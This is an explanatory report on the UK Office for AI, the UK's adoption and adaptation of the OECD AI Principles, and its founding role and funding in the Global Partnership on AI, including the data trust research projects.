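# The UK Office for AI, the OECD AI Principles and the Global Partnership on AI

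## What was the Office for AI, and what did the UK want from international AI policy?

The Office for Artificial Intelligence, or Office for AI, was a small unit of the UK government that ran much of the country's policy on artificial intelligence (AI) from 2018. It joined a new science department in February 2023 and lost its separate name a year later. Most of its work was domestic and covered research funding, training places, and advice to public bodies on buying AI systems. In the same years, governments began trying to agree on common principles for AI. The UK accepted the OECD AI Principles in May 2019, helped found the Global Partnership on AI in June 2020, and joined discussions on AI in the G7 and the Council of Europe. It is hard to establish how much of this the Office itself did, because official documents usually attribute the work to "the UK" or "the government", and several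 departments contributed.

### A unit between two departments

The Office began as industrial policy. In 2017, at the government's request, the computer scientist Wendy Hall and the AI specialist Jérôme Pesenti reviewed how the UK could grow its AI industry. Ministers followed the review in April 2018 with the AI Sector Deal, a package of support worth up to £0.95 billion from government, industry and universities. The UK government's *Government response to House of Lords Artificial Intelligence Select Committee's Report* (2018) lists up to £603 million in newly allocated funding and up to £342 million from existing budgets.

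Ministers created the Office for AI to carry out the AI Sector Deal. The UK government's *AI Sector Deal One Year On* (2019) describes the Office as a joint unit of the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy (BEIS) and the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS). It oversaw the "AI and Data Grand Challenge", one of four long-term priorities in the government's 2017 Industrial Strategy. The Office's mission was to encourage companies and public bodies to adopt AI in responsible and innovative ways, so that the whole country benefited. That description did not include dealing with foreign governments.

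The Office is easy to confuse with two other new bodies, both of which were advisory. The AI Council was a committee of outside experts from companies such as Ocado, DeepMind and Mastercard, as well as from universities and public bodies. The entrepreneur Tabitha Goldstaub chaired it, and the Office served as its secretariat. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) advised more narrowly on what government and regulators should do to keep uses of data and AI safe and ethical. The Office's civil servants, by contrast, worked for ministers and turned policy into programmes. The three bodies' roles did overlap somewhat. In its June 2018 reply to the Lords, the UK government made them jointly responsible for creating data trusts (arrangements for sharing data under agreed rights and responsibilities) and for showing "global leadership on AI".

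Sana Khareghani, a computer scientist and civil servant, headed the Office. Research Professional News said her task was to draw up an implementation plan for each part of the Sector Deal and decide how to measure progress, which is again a domestic brief. Rannia Leontaridi oversaw the Office as a director whose role also covered business growth at BEIS.

The best evidence that the Office had its own international brief is a short speaker biography, Knowledge4Innovation's *Iarla Kilbane-Dawe*. It lists Kilbane-Dawe, who had earlier run the European Space Agency's AI lab in Frascati, as the Office's deputy head, responsible for "International AI Policy, the AI Council and Engagement". The biography is undated, so it shows that international policy was part of a senior official's job at some point, but it cannot tie him to any particular negotiation.

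The Office's earliest recorded contacts abroad were modest. The UK government's list of highlights from the Office's first year includes a meeting with an Italian government delegation, talks to business leaders at an event run by the Japanese embassy, and a workshop with French and Canadian researchers. The most substantial item was a set of guidelines for buying AI in the public sector, which the Office was writing with the World Economic Forum and tested at a meeting in Dalian, China. The list does not include the OECD AI Principles, although the UK had accepted them only two months earlier.

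### The international bodies

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is a Paris-based body of mostly rich democracies that sets policy standards. Its AI Principles are part of a Recommendation that has no legal force. The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) was launched by 14 countries and the EU on 15 June 2020. It supported applied work on responsible AI but could not make rules. The G7 is a group of seven large advanced economies whose leaders and ministers issue joint statements that are only political commitments. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member states and is separate from the EU. It can draw up treaties that bind the countries that ratify them.

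The Council of Europe was the UK's only route to binding international law on AI. The EU was also preparing a binding law, the AI Act, but the UK had left the EU in January 2020 and had no vote on it.

### Regulation at home

The UK's aims for international AI policy depended a good deal on its domestic policy. In April 2018 a House of Lords committee on AI, chaired by the Liberal Democrat peer Tim Clement-Jones, advised that "blanket AI-specific regulation, at this stage, would be inappropriate". The committee thought existing regulators were best placed to judge what their own sectors needed. Clement-Jones (2018) told the Lords in *Artificial Intelligence (Select Committee Report)* that enforcing ethical behaviour was a job for bodies such as the Financial Conduct Authority and the Information Commissioner's Office, so the committee wanted no new AI regulator. The government agreed in June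 2018.

This became known as the sector-led approach. The medicines regulator oversees an AI tool for diagnosing patients, the financial regulator oversees one for approving loans, and the Information Commissioner oversees how both use personal data. The UK has no single statute that covers AI as such.

Three years later ministers were less sure of the approach, though they still defended it in the UK government's *National AI Strategy* (September 2021). They argued that the harms people attribute to AI are often older problems in a new form, and that the details differ so much between uses that a general law could settle little. Individual regulators could also act faster than Parliament could agree on a regime for every sector. But ministers worried that companies working across sectors could face contradictory demands, and that there could be problems that no regulator covered. They also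 worried that AI regulation might be reduced to data protection, when the risks were much broader.

International bodies were by now producing their own approaches to AI across all sectors. Ministers also warned that this activity "could overtake a national effort to build a consistent approach" if the UK took too long to settle its own position.

Ministers asked the Office to test the sector-led position of 2018 against two alternatives: removing existing rules that held back innovation, and adding principles that applied across sectors. The Office was to set out the result in a White Paper (a formal statement of policy) in early 2022, but the government published it about a year late, in March 2023. The White Paper kept the sector-led approach, with existing regulators in charge, and proposed five common principles for them to follow.

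### The aims abroad

In the strategy's short passage on international policy, ministers said they wanted to shape rules that others were still writing, naming the proposed EU AI Act and a possible legal framework from the Council of Europe. They also wanted to "prevent divergence and friction between partners", and promised to act against the use of AI "in the service of authoritarianism and repression", partly by engaging early with countries whose technology rules were less developed.

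Some of the commitments under these aims were concrete. The UK government planned to pilot an AI Standards Hub within six months to coordinate British involvement in writing global technical standards. Over a longer period, it would invest in GPAI and put provisions on emerging technologies, including AI, into trade deals. It also promised to "develop an all-of-government approach to international AI activity" within three months, which suggests the UK still lacked a common plan for its international work on AI in 2021, three years after the Office was created.

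The document's division of labour supports the same conclusion. Ministers credited BEIS with £1 million for GPAI's research on data trusts. The British Standards Institution led on several international standards, the National Cyber Security Centre on a document about the security of data supply chains, and the defence establishment on work with NATO. The strategy names the Office as the author of the coming White Paper but does not mention it in the passage on international governance. Given Kilbane-Dawe's brief, the Office's staff may well have done much of the work behind that passage, but the strategy does not show that they did.

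Ministers explicitly gave trade as a reason to favour international standards, since common technical standards should limit regulatory requirements and technical barriers for companies selling across borders. They also saw standards as an "agile" way to regulate AI, alongside traditional regulation. Any further explanation of why a country in the UK's position would favour flexible standards is inference. The strategy contains no stated preference for voluntary standards over treaties, and ministers wanted shared values to shape international frameworks "whether binding or non-binding".

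The UK's incentives to prefer voluntary principles to a detailed treaty still seem fairly clear. The government had no general AI law and hadn't decided whether it needed one. It could hand voluntary principles to existing regulators without going to Parliament, whereas a detailed treaty might have forced it to decide. Leaving the EU probably strengthened these incentives. British companies selling AI systems in the EU would have to meet rules that the UK no longer helped to write. Seats in other forums therefore became more useful as a way to keep EU and British rules compatible. Ministers also presented leaving as a chance to set their own "pro-innovation approach", which strict international rules would have limited.

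The EU is only a partial explanation, because the government adopted the sector-led approach in 2018 and accepted the OECD AI Principles in 2019, when the UK had voted to leave the EU but was still a member. The UK also took part in the Council of Europe's work on AI, despite its preference for flexibility and the real prospect of a binding treaty.

### What the Lords asked for

The Lords committee had pressed for something more ambitious. When it published its report on 16 April 2018, Clement-Jones said the UK had a "unique opportunity", which included leading the international community on the ethics of AI (UK Parliament, *UK can lead the way on ethical AI, says Lords Committee*, 2018). The committee wanted the government to convene a global summit in London by the end of 2019, where governments, companies, academics and civil society would meet on as equal a footing as possible to develop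 a common framework for the ethical development and use of AI, in line with existing international arrangements.

Gyimah and James (2018), the ministers for science and for digital policy, sent the government's reply on 27 June, and the government published it the next day. The government neither accepted nor rejected the proposed summit. In the two paragraphs that answer the proposal, it listed the new institutions it was setting up and the money in the Sector Deal.

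The Lords debated the exchange on 19 November 2018. Clement-Jones called the government's response "a mixed scorecard", though he credited ministers with accepting the need for an ethical approach "both nationally and internationally". He doubted whether the Sector Deal amounted to a national policy framework and asked if the Office would deliver one. Speaking for the government, Henley (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence (Select Committee Report)*, gave two examples of international activity: the procurement project with the World Economic Forum, and a technology partnership with India to connect businesses, investors and universities. He did not mention the summit. The UK hosted a global AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, but it focused on the safety of the most advanced AI systems, and by then the Office had moved into another department.

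The Lords committee thought the UK's military definition of an autonomous system differed so much from other countries' definitions that it limited the UK's part in international debates on autonomous weapons. The government told the committee that the Ministry of Defence, which handled this subject, had no plans to change the definition. By early 2021 the UK had accepted NATO's definitions of "autonomous" and "autonomy", but it still had no working definition of an autonomous weapon.

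Wiggin's *Government publishes response to House of Lords Liaison Committee Report* describes the Lords' return to AI in December 2020, when the Liaison Committee examined how far the government had acted on the 2018 recommendations. The committee's conclusions on world leadership no longer mentioned the summit. It welcomed GPAI and the UK's role as a founder member, and warned that it would be "a cause for great concern" if the UK became, or seemed, less welcoming to top researchers. It wanted the CDEI, rather than the Office, to lead conversations on putting ethical AI into practice at home and abroad, and to be willing to challenge other governments' unethical uses of AI.

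Ministers from DCMS and BEIS replied on 22 February 2021. The UK government's *Government Response to the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2021) addresses the warning about researchers at length, describing an uncapped visa route for global talent and plans to join Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme. Ministers also pointed to a declaration on AI cooperation that the UK and US had signed in September 2020. They did not comment on GPAI. They made no commitment on the CDEI's international role, saying only that they were considering its future functions.

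The committee had also asked for a Cabinet committee to direct AI policy and for a five-year strategy. The UK government replied that responsibility was split between ministers in DCMS and BEIS, with the Government Digital Service in charge of AI use within government. It added that it was considering a national strategy. The National AI Strategy, published seven months later, covered ten years.

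### The end of the Office

On 7 February 2023 the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, broke up BEIS and moved the digital side of DCMS into a new Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The UK government's *Making Government Deliver for the British People* (2023) announced that DSIT would be formed immediately from the relevant parts of both departments. The paper does not mention the Office, but AI regulation was among DSIT's priorities, and the Office, which had existed to bridge BEIS and DCMS, moved there.

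The Office for AI kept its name for another year. On 6 February 2024, the science secretary, Michelle Donelan, announced in a written statement (Hansard, *Written Statements*, 2024) that the government would "no longer maintain the branding of a separate 'Office for AI'" because AI had become central to the work of DSIT and of government generally. The staff working on AI policy now belonged to an AI policy directorate, and the CDEI became the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit. The unit's old page on the UK government website, *Office for Artificial Intelligence*, now only directs readers to DSIT.

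DSIT no longer exists either, because the government divided its work among other departments in July 2026. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* fact sheet assigns AI strategy to the Cabinet Office.

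## What did the UK accept in the OECD AI Principles, and what did it do with them?

In May 2019 the UK accepted five principles for people and organisations that build or use AI, and five recommendations to governments. Their clearest effect in the UK came almost four years later, when the government's white paper on AI regulation set out five principles of its own and credited the OECD. An official from the Office for AI sat in the group that prepared the OECD text, and ministers had made the Office responsible for producing the white paper.

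### Who wrote the text

The OECD began its policy work on AI in 2016. In May 2018 its Committee on Digital Economy Policy, made up of government delegates, agreed to form an expert group to work out what AI principles should cover. The group met in Paris in September and November 2018, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in January 2019, and in Dubai that February. According to the background note to the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the committee then used the group's final paper to draft a Recommendation, which it approved in mid-March. The OECD Council, the organisation's governing body, adopted it on 22 May 2019.

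The OECD lists 55 members of the expert group. Thirty-three represented countries or the European Commission, and a few of these were academics rather than officials. Business had four seats, trade unions and civil society had two each, and the engineering body IEEE had one. The other 13 members were invited experts from universities, companies and other organisations, including OpenAI and UNESCO.

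The UK's only government member was Edward Teather, a senior policy adviser at the Office for AI. The United States and South Korea had three members each. The two subgroups, on the definition of AI and on the life cycle of AI systems, had moderators from Mexico, Slovenia, the United States and France. The list is good evidence that the Office took part, but it doesn't record what Teather argued for or whether he changed anything.

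Two other people from UK institutions contributed without representing the government. Verity Harding, who co-led the ethics unit of the London AI company DeepMind, was an invited expert. John Shawe-Taylor, head of computer science at University College London, helped one of the subgroups but was not a member of the main group.

The finished text recommends that governments consider "mechanisms, such as data trusts" for sharing data safely and fairly. The mention of data trusts may reflect British influence. By June 2018, three months before the expert group first met, the UK government had committed to creating them. However, the OECD has not published who proposed the phrase.

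### The ten provisions

The five principles apply to "AI actors", the OECD's term for those with an active role in an AI system's life, from design to daily operation:

1. Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being. AI should benefit people and the planet, including by reducing inequality and protecting the environment. A company making speech recognition software, for example, would make sure it worked for people with speech impairments.
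2. Human-centred values and fairness. AI actors should respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, and keep safeguards such as the ability of a person to decide. An employer that uses AI to sort job applications would check that it did not mark women down, and let a manager overrule it.
3. Transparency and explainability. People should know when they are dealing with an AI system, and be able to understand and challenge its results. A bank would tell a customer that software had assessed her loan application, and explain the refusal in plain terms.
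4. Robustness, security and safety. Systems should work properly in normal use, foreseeable misuse and adverse conditions. A carmaker would test its driving software in fog and against hackers, and keep records that allowed it to trace a fault.
5. Accountability. AI actors should answer for the proper functioning of their systems, according to their roles. A hospital and the supplier of its diagnostic software would each be responsible for their own part.

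The recommendations to governments are closer to an industrial policy:

1. Invest in AI research and development, for instance by funding work on detecting bias or by publishing open datasets that protect privacy.
2. Foster a digital ecosystem for AI, for instance by giving university researchers access to powerful computers.
3. Shape an enabling policy environment, for instance by letting a company test a delivery robot under supervision before regulators approve it for general use.
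4. Build human capacity and prepare for changes in the labour market, for instance by retraining office workers whose tasks AI takes over.
5. Co-operate internationally, for instance on common technical standards and comparable statistics.

Much of this suited the UK in 2019. The AI Sector Deal already paid for research and training, and under the third recommendation, governments should review and adapt their rules "as appropriate", which allowed the sector-led approach.

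### What adherence means

Every OECD member has a seat on the Council, so the UK became an adherent when the Council adopted the text, without the ratification a treaty would require. Countries outside the OECD choose separately whether to adhere. AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a reprint of the OECD's announcement, lists the first adherents as the 36 members at the time plus Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania. Taking part in the expert group did not oblige a country to adhere. Russia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates had all sent people to the group, but none of them was among the 42.

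An OECD Recommendation is a political commitment that adherents are expected to "do their best" to carry out, whereas OECD Decisions bind every member that does not abstain. The AI Recommendation contains no penalties or complaints procedure. The OECD argues that such texts can still shape law over time. In its announcement, it cited its privacy guidelines, which underlie many privacy laws in the United States, Europe and Asia.

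The AI Principles quickly gained political support. In June 2019 the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies that includes China, welcomed a set of G20 AI Principles drawn from the OECD text.

The OECD relies on reporting rather than enforcement. The Council told the digital policy committee to monitor what adherents did and to report back within five years. Since 2020 the OECD has asked a contact point in each participating government to describe its AI policies twice a year, and has put the answers in a public database. The database held 1,020 initiatives from 70 jurisdictions by January 2024, according to the five-year report on the Recommendation (OECD, 2024). Governments choose what to submit. A large number of initiatives is evidence of activity, but only weak evidence that AI systems have become fairer or safer.

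### The UK's own principles

In July 2022, the government first proposed principles for AI in all sectors. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Establishing a pro-innovation approach to regulating AI* (2022) listed six. The department said these six "build on the OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence" and demonstrate the UK's commitment to them. It also expected the six to help implement global principles that the UK had "already helped to develop".

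The UK government's white paper of 29 March 2023, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, reduced the six principles to five and again credited the OECD in similar words.

| OECD, May 2019 | UK draft, July 2022 | UK white paper, March 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being | No equivalent | No equivalent |
| Human-centred values and fairness | Fairness | Fairness |
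| Transparency and explainability | Appropriate transparency and explainability | Appropriate transparency and explainability |
| Robustness, security and safety | Two principles: safety; technical security and working as designed | Safety, security and robustness |
| Accountability | Legal persons' responsibility for AI governance | Accountability and governance |
| Ability to challenge an outcome (part of transparency) | Redress or contestability | Contestability and redress |

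The OECD's first principle, on inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being, has no British counterpart. The white paper makes growth an aim of the government's framework but sets no corresponding expectation for AI developers. Ministers placed sustainability outside the framework's scope, along with access to data and computing power.

The UK kept only part of the second OECD principle. Its own fairness principle covers legal rights, unfair discrimination and unfair market outcomes. The UK added the last of these, since the OECD principle does not mention markets. It left out the OECD's references to democratic values, dignity, social justice and labour rights, and its safeguard of human determination. The UK mentions human rights law in its explanation of fairness, but not in the principle itself.

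These omissions were deliberate. Several respondents to the 2022 paper had asked the government to refer to human rights explicitly, and a few had noticed that environmental sustainability was missing. The government replied that it had named neither because it expected regulators to follow existing law when they applied the principles. This is a reasonable answer on human rights, since the Human Rights Act 1998 already binds regulators as public authorities. It works less well for the broader social aims in the OECD's first principle, such as reducing economic inequality, which are mostly not legal duties.

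The two texts are close on transparency. The UK added the word "appropriate" to the title, but the OECD also asks only for information "appropriate to the context". In its 2022 draft, the UK went further than either final text by suggesting that regulators might prohibit unexplainable decisions in some high-risk settings, such as a tribunal. It left this suggestion out of the 2023 principle.

The white paper's principle of safety, security and robustness uses the OECD's three terms in a different order. The draft had split them into two principles, which the government merged because they overlapped. The accountability principle also moved closer to the OECD's version. Under the draft, legal liability always had to rest with an identifiable person or company, whereas the white paper calls for "clear lines of accountability" across an AI system's life.

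The UK gave only one idea, contestability, more prominence than the OECD had. It turned a clause of the OECD's transparency principle into a separate principle, under which people should be able to contest a harmful decision where appropriate. This changed little in practice, because the white paper created no new rights or routes to redress.

The OECD's non-binding principles also call on AI actors directly, while the UK addressed its principles to regulators, who would decide how to apply them to companies. Ministers declined to put the UK principles into law at first, but expected to introduce a duty on regulators to "have due regard" to them later if monitoring showed a need. In February 2024, the UK government's *Implementing the UK's AI regulatory principles* told regulators that the principles were voluntary and that how to consider them was at their discretion.

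### Would the UK have written much the same anyway?

There is a fair case that the UK would have taken the same approach without the OECD principles. Its sector-led approach dates from 2018 and predates the OECD text. When ministers explained why they preferred principles to detailed rules, they cited British sources: their own plan for digital regulation, a taskforce on regulatory reform, the Regulatory Horizons Council, and a review by Patrick Vallance, then the government's chief scientific adviser. They also cited research in which members of the public expected transparency, fairness and accountability in any such framework. The white paper's plan for a regulatory sandbox, where companies test products under supervision, closely matches the OECD's third recommendation, but ministers credited it to Vallance.

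The government also wanted a distinctive position. *Artificial intelligence regulation in the United Kingdom* quotes the 2021 strategy, which aimed for the "most trusted and pro-innovation system" of AI governance in the world. A British official helped to prepare the OECD text, so some of the resemblance could reflect British views that went into it.

The similar wording is harder to explain this way. The OECD's 2019 announcement summarised its fourth principle as saying that AI systems must "function in a robust, secure and safe way throughout their lifetimes", with risks "continually assessed and managed". The white paper's definition uses the same phrase, with "the AI life cycle" replacing "their lifetimes", and adds only that risks should also be identified.

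The definitions of accountability also overlap. The OECD's *Accountability (Principle 1.5)*, a page explaining the principle, defines it as "the expectation that organisations or individuals will ensure the proper functioning" of their AI systems. The white paper defines it almost identically, and both give the example of "providing documentation on key decisions". The first match is strong evidence of who borrowed from whom because the OECD's summary is almost four years older than the white paper, but this one is weaker because the OECD page is undated.

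Even without the OECD, the UK would most likely have published some principles on safety, transparency, fairness and accountability and left regulators to apply them. The OECD text supplied much of the wording and probably influenced the final grouping. Ministers still left out OECD aims that they considered outside the scope of regulation.

### The Office's later work and the OECD's reviews

After 2019 the OECD built a more permanent structure around the Principles. In February 2020 it launched an informal network of experts and its AI Policy Observatory, which hosts the database of national policies. In 2022 it created a Working Party on AI Governance, where government delegates oversee the work. The working party took over the abbreviation AIGO from the 2018 expert group, so the two are easily confused. The white paper describes the UK as an active member of the working party but does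 not name the officials who attended.

The Office's most visible role in this period was on AI compute, the hardware and processing capacity needed to train and run AI systems. Its head, Sana Khareghani, co-chaired the OECD's taskforce on the subject, which falls under the recommendation on digital ecosystems. The OECD found that few adherents had assessed their national capacity and needs, and cited Canada in 2020 and the UK in 2023 as examples of those that had. The UK's review is consistent with the taskforce's aims, but the OECD does not attribute it to the taskforce.

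The OECD reviewed implementation in 2021, 2023 and 2024. In the 2024 report, it said that the UK's principles were "based on the OECD AI Principles" and that the white paper "aligns directly" with them. This is generous, because one of the five OECD principles has no British equivalent. The OECD also had some interest in finding that its standard had been influential.

The report names the Office as an example of a body that coordinates AI policy within government. Most of its other British examples come from different organisations. They include the CDEI's 2020 review of bias in algorithmic decisions, the Alan Turing Institute's research on women in data science, public workshops in Scotland, and a standard for disclosing the public sector's use of algorithms. The OECD also credits the UK with creating data trusts.

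The review was a mild test of performance. The OECD did not grade countries, and it concluded that adherents had made progress on all ten provisions, clearly calling for more effort only on the labour market. Adherents were a little more critical. Some said the main difficulty was turning such general principles into practical measures, and several thought that AI's risks would also require regulation.

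The reporting can also be out of date. The OECD's April 2024 report describes the Office as a unit within DSIT, two months after ministers dropped its name. The UK's contact point added the July 2022 policy paper to the database on 18 May 2026, nearly four years after publication, according to the OECD's entry, *Establishing a pro-innovation approach to regulating AI* (2026). An earlier version of the database may have held the same information.

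### The revisions of 2023 and 2024

The Council first changed the text on 8 November 2023, when it replaced the definition of an AI system. The 2019 version described a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for "human-defined objectives". The new version describes a system that infers from its input how to generate outputs, for objectives that may be explicit or implicit. The Council added "content" to the list of outputs so that the definition clearly covered generative AI, which produces text and images. It also recognised that systems differ in their "autonomy and adaptiveness after deployment".

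The UK had already used those two characteristics, "adaptiveness" and "autonomy", to identify AI in the 2022 paper. It had declined to use the OECD's definition in its own framework, and ministers wrote in 2023 that no general definition of AI had widespread consensus. Autonomy was in the OECD's definition from the start, but adaptiveness was added in 2023. The OECD said it added the term because some systems continue to evolve after their release, which is narrower than the British idea of systems that learn from data in ways people cannot easily follow. British delegates may have suggested the term, but the OECD's published account does not attribute it to any country.

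A broader revision followed on 3 May 2024, based on the five-year report. The OECD added provisions on misinformation, the misuse of AI systems, and responsible business conduct throughout a system's life. It moved the duties to keep traceable records and manage risks from the safety principle to accountability, and it called on governments to make their AI rules compatible with one another.

One addition to the safety principle is that people should be able to override, repair or shut down a system that risks causing undue harm. The OECD's 2024 report proposing this referred to discussions about humans losing control of AI, a key topic at the summit the UK hosted in November 2023. This is better evidence of British influence on the text than anything available from 2019, but it came from the government's later work on AI safety.

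The 2024 revision also widened the gap between the OECD's principles and the UK's own. The OECD put human rights, democratic values and privacy into the title of its second principle and added an explicit reference to environmental sustainability to the first. A year earlier, the UK had chosen not to name human rights or sustainability in its principles. As an OECD member, the UK is also an adherent to the revised text.

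By December 2026 the Principles had 47 adherents. The OECD reports that the EU, the Council of Europe, the United States and the United Nations use its definition of an AI system in their rules or guidance. The OECD has also begun to provide the practical detail that adherents requested in 2024. Its *AI risks and incidents* describes guidance to help companies identify and manage the risks of their AI systems. All OECD members, 17 partner governments and the EU have backed this guidance.

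## What was the Global Partnership on AI, and what did the UK contribute?

The founders of the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) wanted to turn broad principles, such as the OECD's, into practical projects by commissioning and publishing research. Canada and France conceived the partnership and ran its two research centres. The UK contributed experts, an official on loan and £1 million for research. The Office for AI's role in GPAI is clearer than its role in the OECD's work, because a minister credited it with lending the official and GPAI credited it with providing extra funding.

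### From a panel to a partnership

GPAI began as a plan by Canada and France, which hosted the G7 in 2018 and 2019 respectively. On 7 June 2018, in the *Canada-France Statement on Artificial Intelligence* (Government of Canada, 2018), the Canadian prime minister, Justin Trudeau, and the French president, Emmanuel Macron, called for an "international study group" on AI. That December they announced a mandate for an International Panel on AI. The mandate, published by the Prime Minister of Canada, was to guide policy by analysing AI, and to write reports and assessments when members asked for them. The panel was modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments.

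The earliest record of British involvement dates from 16 May 2019, six days before the OECD adopted its AI Principles. After a meeting of G7 digital ministers in Paris, Canada and France announced that the UK, Germany, Italy, India, Japan, New Zealand and the EU had expressed interest in the panel. The Government of Canada's *Canada and France work with international community to support responsible use* (2019) describes further talks with these governments about the panel's design. Expressing interest did not commit the UK to joining, and the announcement doesn't show which British department expressed it or when the UK decided to join.

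Canada and France had planned to launch the panel at the G7 summit in Biarritz in August 2019. They formally proposed it there instead, and every G7 member except the United States supported it, according to Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI* (2024). G7 leaders also welcomed the OECD's offer to help with their work on AI. The same month, a *Nature* editorial, *International AI ethics panel must be independent* (2019), argued that the new body would need protection from undue influence.

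The Next Web's *US joins G7 AI alliance to counter China's influence* (2020) reported that White House officials feared the group would harm American technology companies, even though its recommendations would not be binding. They had some reason to be suspicious, since Canada and France, according to Brookings, saw the panel as a check on the free-market American approach to AI.

Concern about China was the main reason the US gave for changing its mind. In May 2020 the White House's chief technology officer, Michael Kratsios, told the Associated Press that democracies needed shared principles to counter China's record of "twisting technology" in ways that threatened civil liberties. In the same interview, published in Manufacturing Business Technology's *US Joins International AI Panel*, he said Chinese companies were trying to shape United Nations standards on facial recognition. According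 to the South China Morning Post's *US will join G7 artificial intelligence pact*, Kratsios acknowledged that the Trump administration was generally sceptical of multilateral agreements but thought this one was important as a check on China.

The US also wanted to influence the design. Brookings reports that the US supported basing the secretariat at the OECD and suggested the OECD AI Principles as the foundation. The panel became a "partnership" because the administration disliked the resemblance to the IPCC. The French Chamber of Commerce in Singapore's *Launch of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence by 15 Founding Members* reports that Macron had already announced in October 2019, seven months before the US joined, that the OECD would host the secretariat. The choice of the OECD was therefore not simply a concession to the US.

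On 28 May 2020, G7 science and technology ministers agreed to launch GPAI, with an initial focus on the response to COVID-19. Some press reports therefore give 28 May as the launch date. The full group of founders announced the partnership on 15 June.

### Members and structure

GPAI's founders were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, Mexico, New Zealand, Singapore, Slovenia, South Korea, the UK, the US and the EU. In their *Joint statement from founding members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), they promised to support AI that respected human rights and "our shared democratic values", as the OECD Recommendation described them. Members that had not adhered to the Recommendation accepted the same principles through an annex to GPAI's terms of reference.

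GPAI had five main parts:

- The Council brought together the member governments, including at ministerial level.
- The Steering Committee included outside experts as well as governments.
- The working groups carried out the projects. The four original groups covered responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation. Experts also worked on AI and the pandemic.
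- The centres of expertise gave the working groups administrative and research support. Montreal supported the groups on responsible AI and data governance. Paris, where the French computer science institute Inria ran the centre, supported the other two. Japan later added a centre in Tokyo.
- The secretariat at the OECD in Paris supported the Council and the Steering Committee. The OECD was also a permanent observer, as OECD (2020) explained at the launch.

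Governments nominated many of the experts, and others put themselves forward. All of them met once a year as the Multistakeholder Experts Group, and Canada hosted the first meeting in December 2020. One of the best known was Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of deep learning, who co-chaired the working group on responsible AI.

GPAI's publications did not bind its members. The reports carried a notice that they reflected the experts' opinions and not necessarily those of GPAI's member governments. The UK could therefore pay for a report without having to accept its recommendations.

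### British people and money

In April 2021 the Labour MP Darren Jones asked ministers what the UK was contributing to GPAI (date and questioner from StreetGuide's *Artificial Intelligence*, 2021). DCMS answered that the UK had been "a key part" of GPAI and had "helped drive this initiative forward". The full answer, on Parallel Parliament, lists GPAI's working groups, mentions UK experts without naming them, and identifies Joanna Shields as co-chair of the Steering Committee. Shields was chief executive of BenevolentAI, a British company that uses AI to discover drugs.

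The answer's description of GPAI is accurate. The UK was a founding member, and the working groups match those in the founding statement, with pandemic response added. British experts held senior positions. GPAI's *Data Governance Working Group Report* (2022) lists Jeni Tennison, of Connected by Data, as co-chair of that group. Neil Lawrence, a professor at the University of Cambridge, co-led its data trust project. They were the only UK experts among the 43 on the group's list.

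The claim to have driven GPAI forward is harder to support for the period before the launch. The French announcement credited two years of work by French diplomats and their Canadian partners. DCMS also described the British participants as "UK representatives", whereas GPAI stressed that each expert acted "with full independence". The participation of Shields, Tennison and Lawrence is good evidence of British influence in GPAI, but their work was not government policy.

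In a March 2022 speech, *International collaboration on AI and data governance*, the technology minister, Chris Philp, said the Office for AI had seconded an official to help establish the Montreal centre. Philp didn't name the official, but it was very probably Edward Teather, who had represented the UK in the OECD expert group. A 2021 GPAI blog post, *Enabling data sharing for social benefit through data trusts*, asked readers to send comments to the Montreal centre "For the attention of Ed Teather".

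Sources describe the £1 million differently. The National AI Strategy credited it to BEIS and mentioned only data trusts. Six months later, Philp said it had also supported a second project, on "data justice". GPAI wrote that the extra money for its data projects came from the Office for AI. All three accounts could be right, since the Office was partly a BEIS unit and may have managed the department's money. Neither Philp nor GPAI gave a breakdown, but British organisations did much of the research on both projects.

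The Office's only recorded involvement in GPAI is therefore one secondment and some role in the funding. The record does not show who negotiated for the UK in 2019 and 2020.

### The data trust research

A data trust lets a group of people pool data about themselves and appoint an independent trustee to manage it. The trustee has a fiduciary duty (a legal obligation to act in the members' interests) and negotiates with companies or researchers who want to use the data. The arrangement is meant to let people who could not bargain individually with a large company do so together, and to give AI developers access to data they could not otherwise use.

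The UK was interested in data trusts before GPAI existed. Hall and Pesenti had recommended exploring them in their 2017 review. In 2018 the Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, began to study them with the Office for AI and the funding agency Innovate UK. Three pilots ran between December 2018 and March 2019. According to WILDLABS, a conservation technology network, the Office funded the pilots on illegal wildlife trade and food waste, while Innovate UK funded the one on public services in Greenwich.

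GPAI's project started in 2021 with a statement defining a data trust. The Open Data Institute and the Aapti Institute, an Indian research organisation, then surveyed 45 practitioners and researchers, and Aapti reviewed the law in 11 jurisdictions. The project team's summary, *Creating real-world data trusts*, reported growing agreement on what data trusts were for, but the role of the trustee, the most distinctive part of the idea, still needed work. In GPAI's *Data Governance Working Group Report* (2021), the working group hoped to move on to "practical pilot opportunities" related to climate change.

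The two institutes carried out the next stage between November 2021 and March 2022, with support from the Data Trusts Initiative, another British project. They interviewed 17 experts, drew up a list of climate problems, and chose three cases:

1. Cycling in London, where cyclists would share data to improve the design of cycle routes.
2. Small farms in India, where farmers would pool data in return for more tailored advice.
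3. Indigenous people displaced by climate change in Peru, where a trust would look after records of their experiences and control who could see them.

The researchers held a two-hour online workshop on each case, with about 12 participants on average, followed by individual design sessions. More than 50 organisations took part in the project. The team then assessed each proposal on criteria such as whether the community had a reason to organise and someone to lead it, whether there was clear demand for the data, whether local law could support a trust, and whether the trust could pay for itself.

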